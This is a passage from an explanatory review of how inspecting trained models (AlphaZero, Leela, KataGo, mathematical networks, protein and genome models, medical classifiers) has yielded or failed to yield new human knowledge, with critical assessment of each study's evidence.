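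This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the examples in the article, fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that took self-play 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations to reach. But students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions, so part of what the prototypes teach may be strong chess in general rather than the concept they share.

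The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers extracted basis directions from the activations for AlphaZero's games, u₁ᴬ, u₂ᴬ and so on, and did the same for human games. They then measured how well the first k directions of each set could rebuild the concept vector:

novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢᴴ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᴬ‖²

Both sums run from i = 1 to k. The score is positive when AlphaZero's directions leave the smaller error, and a concept passed only if the score was positive for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one. Of a thousand candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

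The novelty score is weaker evidence than its name suggests. It compares a vector with positions from grandmasters' games, but grandmasters know ideas that they seldom get to play. The candidate vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably biases the comparison towards AlphaZero's directions.

### Four players and thirteen concepts

The four grandmasters who took part had all held a world championship title. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero's play well because he had analysed its games as a co-author of McGrath's study.

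Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they chose a move in four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuation. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or third phase. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The researchers report that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, which seems to count the first set twice.

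| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Every grandmaster improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. These counts are new in the journal version. The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gave percentages, including 44% for the fourth player's final score, which fits 7 of 16. The journal's table lists that score as 7 of 15 but still shows a gain of 6 points, which matches 7 of 16. The journal version also adds a breakdown by concept, in which scores rose on eight of the thirteen, stayed level on three and fell on two.

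In one puzzle for a concept that a grandmaster did learn, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, where a black pawn can chase it away, and then moves it back to the grandmaster's square. The only difference is that Black's pawn has advanced. That pawn was sheltering Black's king, so White can now give up its queen, the strongest piece, for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. If the pawn had not moved, the same exchange would lose. In a second puzzle for this concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later gives up a pawn from in front of its own king. Both plans improve the placement of the pieces and prepare a sacrifice that breaks the usual rules about material and king safety. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

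Another of AlphaZero's ideas suggests why five concepts brought no gain. White's queen and rooks are lined up against Black's weakened king. AlphaZero withdraws the queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, whereas most players would press the attack. AlphaZero's plan takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, which gives a player very little idea of when to use it. Even after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the players called one idea "hard to spot".

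### Did the grandmasters learn concepts?

Eleven extra puzzles across thirteen concepts is an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12 and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If scores rise on eight concepts, fall on two and change by eleven in total, the usual formula gives at least about 0.32. The average gain would then be up to 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still respectable evidence of a gain, but much weaker than the reported error implies. A cruder check counts only whether scores rose or fell. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more rises out of ten would occur about once in eighteen tries.

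The study had no untaught comparison group, which matters more than its size. The researchers used random positions as a control for the student networks but had no control for the players. After seeing twelve AlphaZero solutions, a grandmaster may have worked out that the obvious move is usually wrong in these puzzles. The journal version acknowledges this possible priming but argues that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious moves anyway. That is plausible, but the first player's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that such a hint could have helped. Another group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles from other concepts before taking the same final test. If that group improved as much, the players would have learned AlphaZero's style, and the individual concepts would have mattered little.

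AlphaZero also supplied the answers. A grandmaster who chose another good move scored nothing, so the results measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as playing strength. The two should usually rise together, because AlphaZero is far stronger than any person. But AlphaZero's training runs differ so much in the opening that a second strong engine would have been a useful independent check.

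A critic writing on Lichess doubts that the players lacked concepts at all. The critic argues that strong players know about provoking a weakness and often see the idea, but reject it because they miss one critical move further down the line, such as the queen sacrifice. On this account, AlphaZero's advantage in the bishop puzzle is calculation, which Schut and colleagues wanted to exclude. Their method makes it hard to tell the difference because a search picks the lines that define the concept. The objection doesn't explain the improvement, though, since looking at a few solutions should not make anyone calculate better. If the gain is real, the players probably learned where to focus their calculation. Schut and colleagues say that the individual elements were mostly familiar but the combination was new.

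The study is mixed evidence for microscope AI. The researchers didn't translate the vectors into chess advice. They drew a graph linking one concept to known ones such as "space" and "recapture", but admit that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's examples have in common. The players learned from AlphaZero's moves, as players of chess and Go already did. The researchers used the network's internals to select which positions to teach, picking a few groups out of an enormous number and discarding those that didn't help a student. This is useful, and more than Filan knew of in Go, but it falls short of reading knowledge out of a network. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, which seems fair.

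### When the inside and the output disagree

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied how Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, chooses a move. They switched off its search and used only the network that proposes moves, which processes each square of the board the way a language model processes a word. From a large collection of chess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a smaller version did not.

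They then swapped activations, as in the test that turned Paris into Rome. They replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board. In the middle layers, one of the most important squares was the one the player would move to after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations could cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. A probe predicted this later move with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this depends heavily on the position.

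These findings are more about the program than about chess, but they matter for Hubinger's audit. Leela's move network learned to look ahead by itself while being trained to predict the choices of an outside search. Looking ahead in chess is very different from pursuing a hidden goal, but a model trained only to predict can learn some of the mechanisms of search. Jenner and colleagues found the look-ahead in Leela partly because they knew which squares to examine.

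Leela also shows that a network can compute the right answer and not give it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output was different. Some of the correct moves led to immediate checkmate. Most of the puzzles required a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. The look-ahead was working normally, since the future moves were still readable and still affected the output.

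Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They shifted the activations of a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6% to about 92%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The search that generates Leela's training data put an average of 93% of its effort into the correct move, so the override doesn't come from the training objective.

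This is a good argument for looking inside Leela's network, since anyone who only watched it play would conclude that it couldn't solve these positions. It also makes concept vectors harder to interpret, because a direction in the activations may represent a sound idea that the network fails to act on, or a habit that helps in most games but hurts in a few. Schut and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the moves that AlphaZero's search preferred, and Sandmann and colleagues found that search recovers many of Leela's forgotten solutions.

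Other researchers have tried sparse autoencoders on game networks, with uneven results. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) combines them with Schut's idea of concepts that unfold over a sequence of moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) tests them on networks that play chess and Othello, which are useful for this because the true state of the board is known. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders added nothing for a network that plays this box-pushing puzzle, since every interpretable feature they found was already visible in one of the network's own channels, usually at least as clearly.

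### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

A concept taken from a strong program inherits the program's mistakes, and even superhuman programs can make serious ones. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones. The attack worked even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

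KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training, but the weakness survived. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developer added more positions, and the researchers trained another attacker, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at a much deeper search. People can easily handle these shapes, so in Schut's notation this belongs to H−M, the knowledge that people have and the machine lacks.

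Schut's method could not catch such an error in KataGo. It treats the line the search chooses as the better one, so a vector for "this group is safe" would contain the same mistake about rings, and a test that used KataGo's moves as the answers would mark the mistake correct. The student networks wouldn't expose it either, because they learn to copy the teacher. Players would discover the mistake only by testing the idea against an opponent who knew about the ring, or with a different kind of engine.

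## How has inspecting trained models led to new mathematics?

Go players who learn from KataGo may discover its mistakes only by losing games. Mathematicians have a better check, because they can try to prove the ideas they get from a network. Since a proof depends only on its own steps, it holds even if the network often gave wrong answers or the people who studied it misread it. An idea taken from a model therefore doesn't have to explain the model faithfully, as long as it leads to a precise statement that somebody can prove.

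### From a trained network to a theorem

*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021), by a team of DeepMind researchers and university mathematicians, presents a procedure for finding new mathematics by inspecting trained models, along with results in two branches of mathematics. The procedure starts from a guess that two descriptions of the same objects are related. In the paper's toy example, the objects are solid shapes with flat faces. One description lists a shape's numbers of vertices and edges, its volume and its surface area, and the other gives its number of faces. The researchers compute both descriptions for many objects, train a network to predict the second from the first, and test it on objects it has not seen. If the network predicts better than chance, there is probably a relation to find. If it doesn't, they have learned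 little, since a relation may exist but be too complicated for the network to learn.

They then ask which inputs the prediction depends on. For each input xᵢ they calculate

rᵢ = average over all examples of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where L is the loss. A large rᵢ means that small changes in that input make a big difference to how well the network predicts. In the toy example, vertices and edges should matter far more than volume and surface area, and a mathematician might then guess Euler's formula, faces = edges − vertices + 2. (A cube has 12 edges, 8 vertices and 6 faces.) With a conjecture in hand, the mathematician looks for counterexamples, revises the statement, perhaps trains another network, and finally tries to prove it.

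This is a shallower look inside a network than circuit analysis or sparse autoencoders provide. It shows which inputs matter, but not how the network computes with them.

### Two ways of describing a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop. Some invariants are geometric. For most knots, the space around the loop has a natural "hyperbolic" geometry, with definite lengths and a finite volume. Other invariants, such as the signature, are algebraic. To compute the signature, mathematicians colour the regions of a flat drawing of the knot black and white like a checkerboard. The black regions, joined at the crossings, form a surface whose edge is the knot. A matrix records how loops on this surface link with one another. The signature is a whole number, equal to the number of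 the matrix's positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones, plus a correction for how the surface twists along its edge.

Nobody had connected a knot's signature to its hyperbolic geometry. Davies and colleagues trained a small network, with three hidden layers of 300 units, to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. The data included all of the roughly 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random larger ones. On knots it had not seen, the network predicted the signature correctly 78% of the time, compared with 25% for a baseline guess, and was never off by more than 2.

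Three of the inputs mattered most, and a network trained on those three alone did equally well. All three describe the shape of a tube around the knot. Thickening the loop until it touches itself produces a tube whose surface is flat in hyperbolic geometry, so one can cut it open and lay it out as a parallelogram. One side, the longitude λ, runs once along the knot, and the other, the meridian μ, runs once around the tube the short way. If λ lies along the horizontal axis, it is a real number, while μ is a complex number with a real and an imaginary part.

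The mathematicians combined these three numbers into one, which they called the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|²

If you start on the meridian and walk along the tube at a right angle to it until you meet it again, you have travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians. That number is the slope, and it is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle. Across the data, the slope was roughly twice the signature. For the knot 12a52, the longitude λ is 27.72 and the meridian μ is −1.28 + 0.51i, which gives a slope of −18.6, while twice its signature of −8 is −16. For the simpler stevedore knot, the slope is 1.83 and the signature is 0. A straight-line model using only the slope matched the network's 78% accuracy.

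Davies and colleagues first conjectured that the gap between the two never exceeds a bound set by the hyperbolic volume:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ · vol(K) + c₂

Here σ(K) is the signature, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers. The conjecture held in several large datasets. The researchers then built about 36,000 unusual knots from braids to look for counterexamples, and found some. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of knots that shows why the conjecture fails. If three strands of a knot that run in the same direction are given q full twists, the slope changes by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q, so the gap grows with every twist. The volume stays below a fixed limit, so no choice of c₁ and c₂ can work.

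The statement they finally proved is

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

where inj(K), the injectivity radius, measures how much room there is around every point outside the tube before the space wraps round on itself. It shrinks when strands are heavily twisted, which loosens the bound just where the first conjecture failed. For typical knots it isn't very small. The researchers' examples show that c must be at least 0.234, and they suspect that 0.3 is enough. They also proved a version that replaces the injectivity radius with corrections for certain short loops.

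The first conjecture was false, although millions of examples supported it. In chess, a similar claim might have survived as advice that is almost always good.

### Did the network do much of the work?

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that both the paper and its press coverage overstated the role of AI. He split the knot project into eleven steps and found that only two used machine learning: seeing that the signature was predictable, and narrowing the inputs to three. People chose the invariants, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis also doubted that the project needed a neural network. Deep learning does best when there are thousands of raw inputs with a very complicated relation to the output, as with images. The knot problem had twelve inputs, only three of which mattered, and a simple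 formula. With nearly three million examples to work from, he expected conventional statistics to be enough.

The mathematicians' own account gives him some support. In one place, Davies, Juhász and colleagues credit machine learning with revealing the relation between the signature and the real part of μ. In another, they describe initial scatter plots of several invariants, in which this relation was the strongest and most surprising. Whichever came first, a plot of the two quantities was enough to show the relation. The mathematicians then needed geometry, which the network didn't supply, to get from that relation to the slope. Researchers have since repeated the analysis with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which are designed to be easier to read as formulas.

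An earlier team also used a simple model, according to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026). They applied logistic regression, a basic statistical method, to a question about symmetry groups in physics. By examining which inputs the model relied on, they formed a new conjecture, which mathematicians then proved. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises always trying simple models first, since they often match deep networks on structured mathematical data.

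Davies and colleagues had already argued that traditional methods become less useful, or fail entirely, for objects as complicated as graphs. That is a much better defense of their second result than of their knot result, and Davis agreed that the network played a much larger role in the second.

The second result concerns permutations, the ways of reordering a list. Mathematicians associate certain pairs of permutations with a large network of nodes and arrows, called the Bruhat interval, and a short formula, called the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. A conjecture from the early 1980s is that the network without its labels is enough to determine the polynomial. People struggle to develop an intuition for these networks because they can have 362,880 nodes even for lists of nine items.

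Davies and colleagues trained a network on graphs of this kind and picked out the nodes to which its predictions were most sensitive. Arrows for swaps that involve the first or last item of the list appeared more often than expected between those nodes. The researchers had not given the network the labels that identify these swaps, and the pattern held over ten retrainings. It led the mathematicians to discover that every interval splits into a hypercube (a cube in any number of dimensions) and a graph from the next smaller group of permutations. They proved that one particular split yields the polynomial through an explicit formula. They also conjectured that any such split does, which would settle the old conjecture if true. They checked the new conjecture on about three million intervals, plus more than 130,000 from larger groups.

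Davis acknowledged that here the mathematicians learned something from the network that they had not anticipated. He still thought "guiding intuition" was the wrong description, because the network only separated important features from unimportant ones. Williamson (2023), one of the mathematicians on the project, doesn't answer Davis directly in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*, but he makes modest claims for the project. He calls getting from a trained network to human understanding "notoriously difficult", and writes that the hypercubes led to a conjecture only after considerable work. He thinks deep learning is most useful for the intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns or deciding where a counterexample might lie.

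### Why could a classifier guess the rank?

Another discovery began with a classifier whose high accuracy no one could explain. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − x. Its rank describes how plentiful its solutions in fractions are, and rank 0 means there are only finitely many. Mathematicians can also count solutions modulo a prime p. If there are N, including an extra "point at infinity", they define aₚ = p + 1 − N. The curve above has 8 points modulo 5, so a₅ = 5 + 1 − 8 = −2.

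Simple classifiers predicted a curve's rank well from its list of aₚ values. To find out why, Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov averaged aₚ over many curves of the same rank and similar complexity, and plotted the average against p. The averages rose and fell in waves that differed with the rank. The four called these patterns murmurations, after the shifting shapes of starling flocks. Number theorists had studied these quantities for decades without noticing the waves. The classifiers' success prompted the investigation, though the averages can be computed without a classifier.

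Martin (2025), in *Variations on murmurations*, describes how the subject developed. Andrew Sutherland's extensive computations clarified the patterns and indicated that other families of objects have them too. Zubrilina (2023), in *Murmurations*, then proved that murmurations exist for a large class of modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Every elliptic curve with rational coefficients corresponds to a modular form, but most modular forms don't come from such curves, so an average over all the forms doesn't settle what happens for the curves alone. Other researchers have found murmurations in several more families.

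### When the mechanism gave the idea

In the cases so far, people learned that a relation existed, or which inputs it involved. Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) went further in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* by extracting an algorithm from a network's internal workings. A Dyck path is a sequence of equally many up and down steps that never falls below its starting level. The zeta map turns each Dyck path into another one, and mathematicians already had several descriptions of it. The map was a good test because the right answers were known, but a new way of computing them would still be a discovery.

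Large transformers learned the map with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then shrank the model to one encoder layer and one decoder layer, with one attention head, and trained it on paths with 13 up steps. They tracked which input steps the model attended to as it produced each output step. It started at the highest points of the path and worked down, giving almost no attention to the up steps. Blocking attention to the up steps barely reduced accuracy. A linear probe predicted a step's level from the activations with 84% accuracy.

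From this Huang and colleagues wrote down the "scaffolding map". It lists a path's steps by the level at which each one ends, from highest to lowest, going from right to left within each level. For example, the steps of the path up, up, down, down, up, down end at levels 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The map first lists the second step (up), the only one that ends at level 2. Next come the fifth, third and first steps (up, down, up), which end at level 1, and then the sixth and fourth (both down), which end at level 0. The output is up, up, down, up, down, down.

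Huang and colleagues proved that this procedure gives the zeta map for paths of every length, up to a convention about reading direction. The theorem holds even though the network carried out only a "fuzzy" version of the procedure and, as they note, even small models can reach different solutions from different random starts. The addition networks in Nanda's study also contained a readable algorithm, but it used familiar trigonometry. Huang's network yielded an apparently new description, although the map was already known and the network was tiny.

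Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the whole cycle in *PatternMiner*. In their system, a language-model agent generates data, trains small models, interprets them, proposes conjectures, searches for counterexamples and attempts proofs. They applied the system to five well-known problems in algebraic combinatorics and reported new theorems on four.

It is less clear how much the interpretation contributed. One problem was to determine when certain whole numbers that count geometric arrangements are zero. Transformers trained on examples pointed the agent to a condition that mathematicians already knew. The new theorems came from collecting difficult cases and from direct computation. The researchers also had to redirect the agent at a decisive point, telling it to seek a general construction because it kept looking for ever larger individual examples. In one test, features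 from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.9854 out of 1, while random combinations of the same activations scored 0.9855. However, in a controlled comparison, evidence from interventions on a network helped the agent find a rule that generalised better.

One of the new theorems limited how the conjecture about Bruhat intervals could fail. It soon became redundant because, as Zeng and colleagues note, OpenAI resolved the conjecture. The resolution alone doesn't confirm the hypercube formula, since the graph could determine the polynomial even if the formula failed for some splits.

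### What a proof cannot supply

A proof can check an idea only after a network has found it, and networks miss some very simple patterns. Williamson gives the example of parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A standard network trained on only a tenth of the strings of length ten doesn't reliably learn the rule, because changing any single digit reverses the answer. Many functions in pure mathematics behave like this. He and his colleagues had little success with the Möbius function, which depends on how a number factors into primes.

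The format of the data can matter just as much. Williamson trained a network on reorderings of 35 numbers to predict where the list drops from one entry to the next, and it learned this within seconds. It got almost no answers right when the task was to predict the drops in the reordering that undoes the first. When he supplied each reordering as a grid of 0s and 1s instead of a list, the two tasks became equally easy.

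## What has been discovered inside models trained on biological, medical and social data?

Biology and social science have no proofs, so an idea from a model has to pass an experiment or a test on new data. As in the weak sense of microscope AI, researchers hope that models which outperform human methods have learned something people missed.

### Rediscovery in protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings by guessing hidden letters. Evolution tends to preserve combinations of amino acids that do something useful, such as holding a fold in place or binding a metal ion, and a model has to learn some of these combinations to guess well.

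In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) looked for these patterns in the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model. This version has six layers, each of which represents an amino acid as 320 numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on five million protein sequences to rewrite those numbers as a few active features from a dictionary of 10,240. Then they compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators have marked the known parts of proteins.

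The comparison needed its own scoring rule, because features are often much narrower than the database's labels. One feature responds to just two positions in a type of domain (a self-contained section of a protein) that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fires in the wrong place, so its precision is 1. But it catches only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, so its recall is 0.011. The usual combined score,

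F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

is then about 0.02, which makes a perfect detector look useless. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the feature fired anywhere inside it. The feature marks every one of these domains in the test proteins, so its recall and its F1 both rise to 1.

On this generous measure, up to 2,548 features in a single layer scored above 0.5 for some labelled concept, and together they covered 143 of the 433 concepts tested. At most 46 single neurons in a layer passed the same threshold, covering 15 concepts. Simon and Zou repeated the procedure on a copy of ESM-2 whose weights they had shuffled. Its features still included hundreds of detectors for individual amino acids but none for the biological concepts, so the detectors for those concepts depend on training.

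All of these matches are rediscoveries, since a feature counts only if it fits an existing label. The selection procedure also favoured rediscovery, because Simon and Zou trained twenty autoencoders for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot. They would have discarded an autoencoder that captured more unknown biology but less known biology.

Fewer than 20% of the features match Swiss-Prot labels, so anything new would have to be among the rest. To describe these, Simon and Zou had the language model Claude label features automatically, as OpenAI researchers had done for neurons with GPT-4. Across 1,200 features, the activations Claude predicted from its descriptions typically had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual activations. Simon and Zou also gave Claude the proteins' database entries, so its descriptions drew on what biologists had already recorded.

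The most useful results came from apparent mistakes. One feature marks a position in the Nudix box, a short motif that binds metal ions. It fired strongly on a protein with no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, although every other protein that activated it so strongly had one. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for that protein in InterPro, another database. They filled in a missing label for a kind of protein-cutting domain in the same way. A third feature suggests where certain bacterial enzymes hold a sugar compound and a magnesium ion. No database confirms those sites, and Simon and Zou say the sites still need validation.

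The researchers also tested whether the model uses its features. Collagen, the protein in skin and tendons, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and several features respond to this pattern. When the researchers turned up these features on one glycine, the model became more likely to predict glycine three places further along, where they had changed nothing.

InterPLM has since appeared in *Nature Methods*, and other teams have reported similar findings. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found features in ESM-2 for everything from small structural elements to whole domains, and argue that such features can help to generate hypotheses. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) also found interpretable features, which they reported in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model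 representations*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. This agreement is good evidence that protein models contain biological information that people can interpret, but it doesn't confirm any particular new motif.

Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in the preprint *MotifAE Reveals Functional Motifs from Protein Language Model*, look for new motifs more directly. Laboratory methods for finding motifs are slow, and databases such as ELM list only a few hundred. Hou, Liu and Shen's method, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, needs no labels. According to another version of the work, *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, they applied it to an ESM-2 with 650 million parameters, about eighty times as many as in Simon and Zou's, and used 40,960 features. A motif found this way is still a candidate until someone tests it in a laboratory.

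Researchers with a practical question often adapt a model to it first, which makes the features harder to interpret. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applied Simon and Zou's design to a model given extra training to predict how much heat nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, can withstand. The paper acknowledges that the resulting features depend on that extra training. They may reflect the heat measurements as much as what the model had learned from proteins in general.

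In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue that the features found in protein models correspond to well-established concepts, and that interpretability explains the model and not the world. They add that similar tools, applied to models of single cells, have mostly found genes that are active together and not what controls them. Their criticism fits most of Simon and Zou's results. The Nudix motif is a small exception, because the model's features led people to a motif that really was in the protein, though biologists had already recorded it elsewhere.

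### A virus detector in a genome model

Evo 2 is a language model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life. Its developers also trained a sparse autoencoder on it, and one feature, number 19,746, corresponded to prophages. A prophage is viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome, where it can lie dormant for generations. Nobody had labelled any prophages for the model, but biologists already knew about them, so this is another rediscovery.

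An outside team then tested the feature on every genome in the test set of *LAMBDA*, its benchmark for finding prophages with genome models. On some genomes, the feature fired cleanly on the prophages. On others, it gave a noisy background signal or fired in places unrelated to prophages. The team added a step that groups nearby signals, then measured accuracy with a coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The feature averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier that used Evo 2.

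In DeepMind's tests on harmful requests, a purpose-built detector also beat sparse features. Here the gap is fairly small, and the feature came from a search that wasn't aimed at viruses. Still, a scientist who judged the feature only by its cleanest examples would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and Prima Mente, which builds AI models for brain diseases, claimed to have found something new. Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a model with seven billion parameters, on human DNA sequences and methylation, the small chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. It then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using cell-free DNA, the short pieces of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. The blood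 samples came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that linear probes could recover a fragment's length and methylation from the last layer of Pleiades, but much less about where in the genome it came from. To find out which of these signals the classifier uses, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and calculated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the total contribution, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

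Fragment length has a plausible biological meaning. DNA in a cell winds around spools of protein called nucleosomes, and when a cell dies, enzymes tend to cut between the spools. A fragment of 167 base pairs is about the length wound around one spool plus the connecting stretch. When the researchers plotted the model's representations of fragments of different lengths, the representations formed a U-shaped curve with special points at such lengths. The post is inconsistent about the curvature near 167, describing it as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

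The researchers then built a much simpler classifier without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short pieces, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measures. They redrew the training sample 100 times and kept the eleven measures that were useful in at least 90 of the draws. They tested a standard statistical model using these eleven measures on 25 new people from a separate study called OPTIMA.

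The team scored each classifier by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing would score 0.5, and the length classifier scored 0.78. Classifiers built the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54, respectively. Combining all three measures gave 0.84.

With only 25 people, these numbers are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for the length classifier and 0.29 to 0.79 for the methylation classifier, so the test can't show whether length is the better signal. OPTIMA is an Oxford study, like the one that supplied the training samples. Fragment length could differ between patients and healthy people because of how clinics collected or stored the blood, and Goodfire says the signal may come from such a confounder. The classifier did no better than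 guessing on Parkinson's disease (0.51), which the company takes as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that relied on some peculiarity of the Oxford samples could also fail on Parkinson's.

Researchers in this case used interpretability to choose which measurements to try. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to look for tumours, so someone could have tested them for Alzheimer's without a model, but apparently nobody had done so systematically. The research post describes the work as an early proof of concept, with tests in larger groups under way. Goodfire's customer page describes it as "identifying a novel class of biomarkers" and gives approval by the US drug regulator as the goal. No peer-reviewed paper supports that stronger wording.

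### A new class of antibiotics

The discovery with the best experimental support used a shallower kind of explanation. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (*Nature*, 2023), Wong and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see whether each one stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether it harmed human cells. They trained neural networks that take a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds to predict both results, and then applied them to about twelve million other compounds.

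For compounds that looked effective and harmless, the researchers searched for a "rationale", a part of the molecule that is enough by itself to make the network predict antibiotic activity. Compounds that share a rationale form a candidate class. The researchers tested 283 compounds and found that active ones were more common in the classes based on rationales. One class worked against MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and reduced infections in mice.

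The tests on bacteria in a dish and on mice were far stronger evidence than a match with a database, because their results didn't depend on the network being right. The class of antibiotics was also new. However, the explanation was fairly thin, since it identified the part of a molecule on which the prediction depended but not what that part does to a bacterium. The discovery also relied heavily on the networks' outputs, which cut twelve million compounds down to a number that people could examine. The study is partly microscope AI and partly an ordinary use of predictions.

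### Seeing that a signal exists without being able to name it

Sometimes a network's success proves that a pattern exists, but nobody can say what it is. In *Lymphocyte Classification from Hoechst Stained Slides with Deep Learning*, Cooper and colleagues (2022) trained an image network to recognise immune cells. Pathologists normally identify these cells with antibodies that attach to particular proteins on them, such as CD3. The network was given only images of a cheap stain that binds to DNA and doesn't show those proteins. It could still pick out the cells that carried CD3, so the appearance of the DNA must hold some information about the protein. Cooper and colleagues also examined which parts of the images the network relied on, and concluded that it used previously unknown features of cell shape. The antibody stain confirmed the network's predictions, but it can't confirm this explanation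 of how the network made them.

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) describes a similar case in medicine, a network by Pierson and colleagues that predicts patients' pain from knee X-rays better than clinicians can. Knees evidently have physical defects that medicine doesn't yet understand, but Pierson's study couldn't isolate them. Ludwig and Mullainathan set out to turn such signals into hypotheses that people can state, in a study of judges.

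### What mug shots revealed about judges

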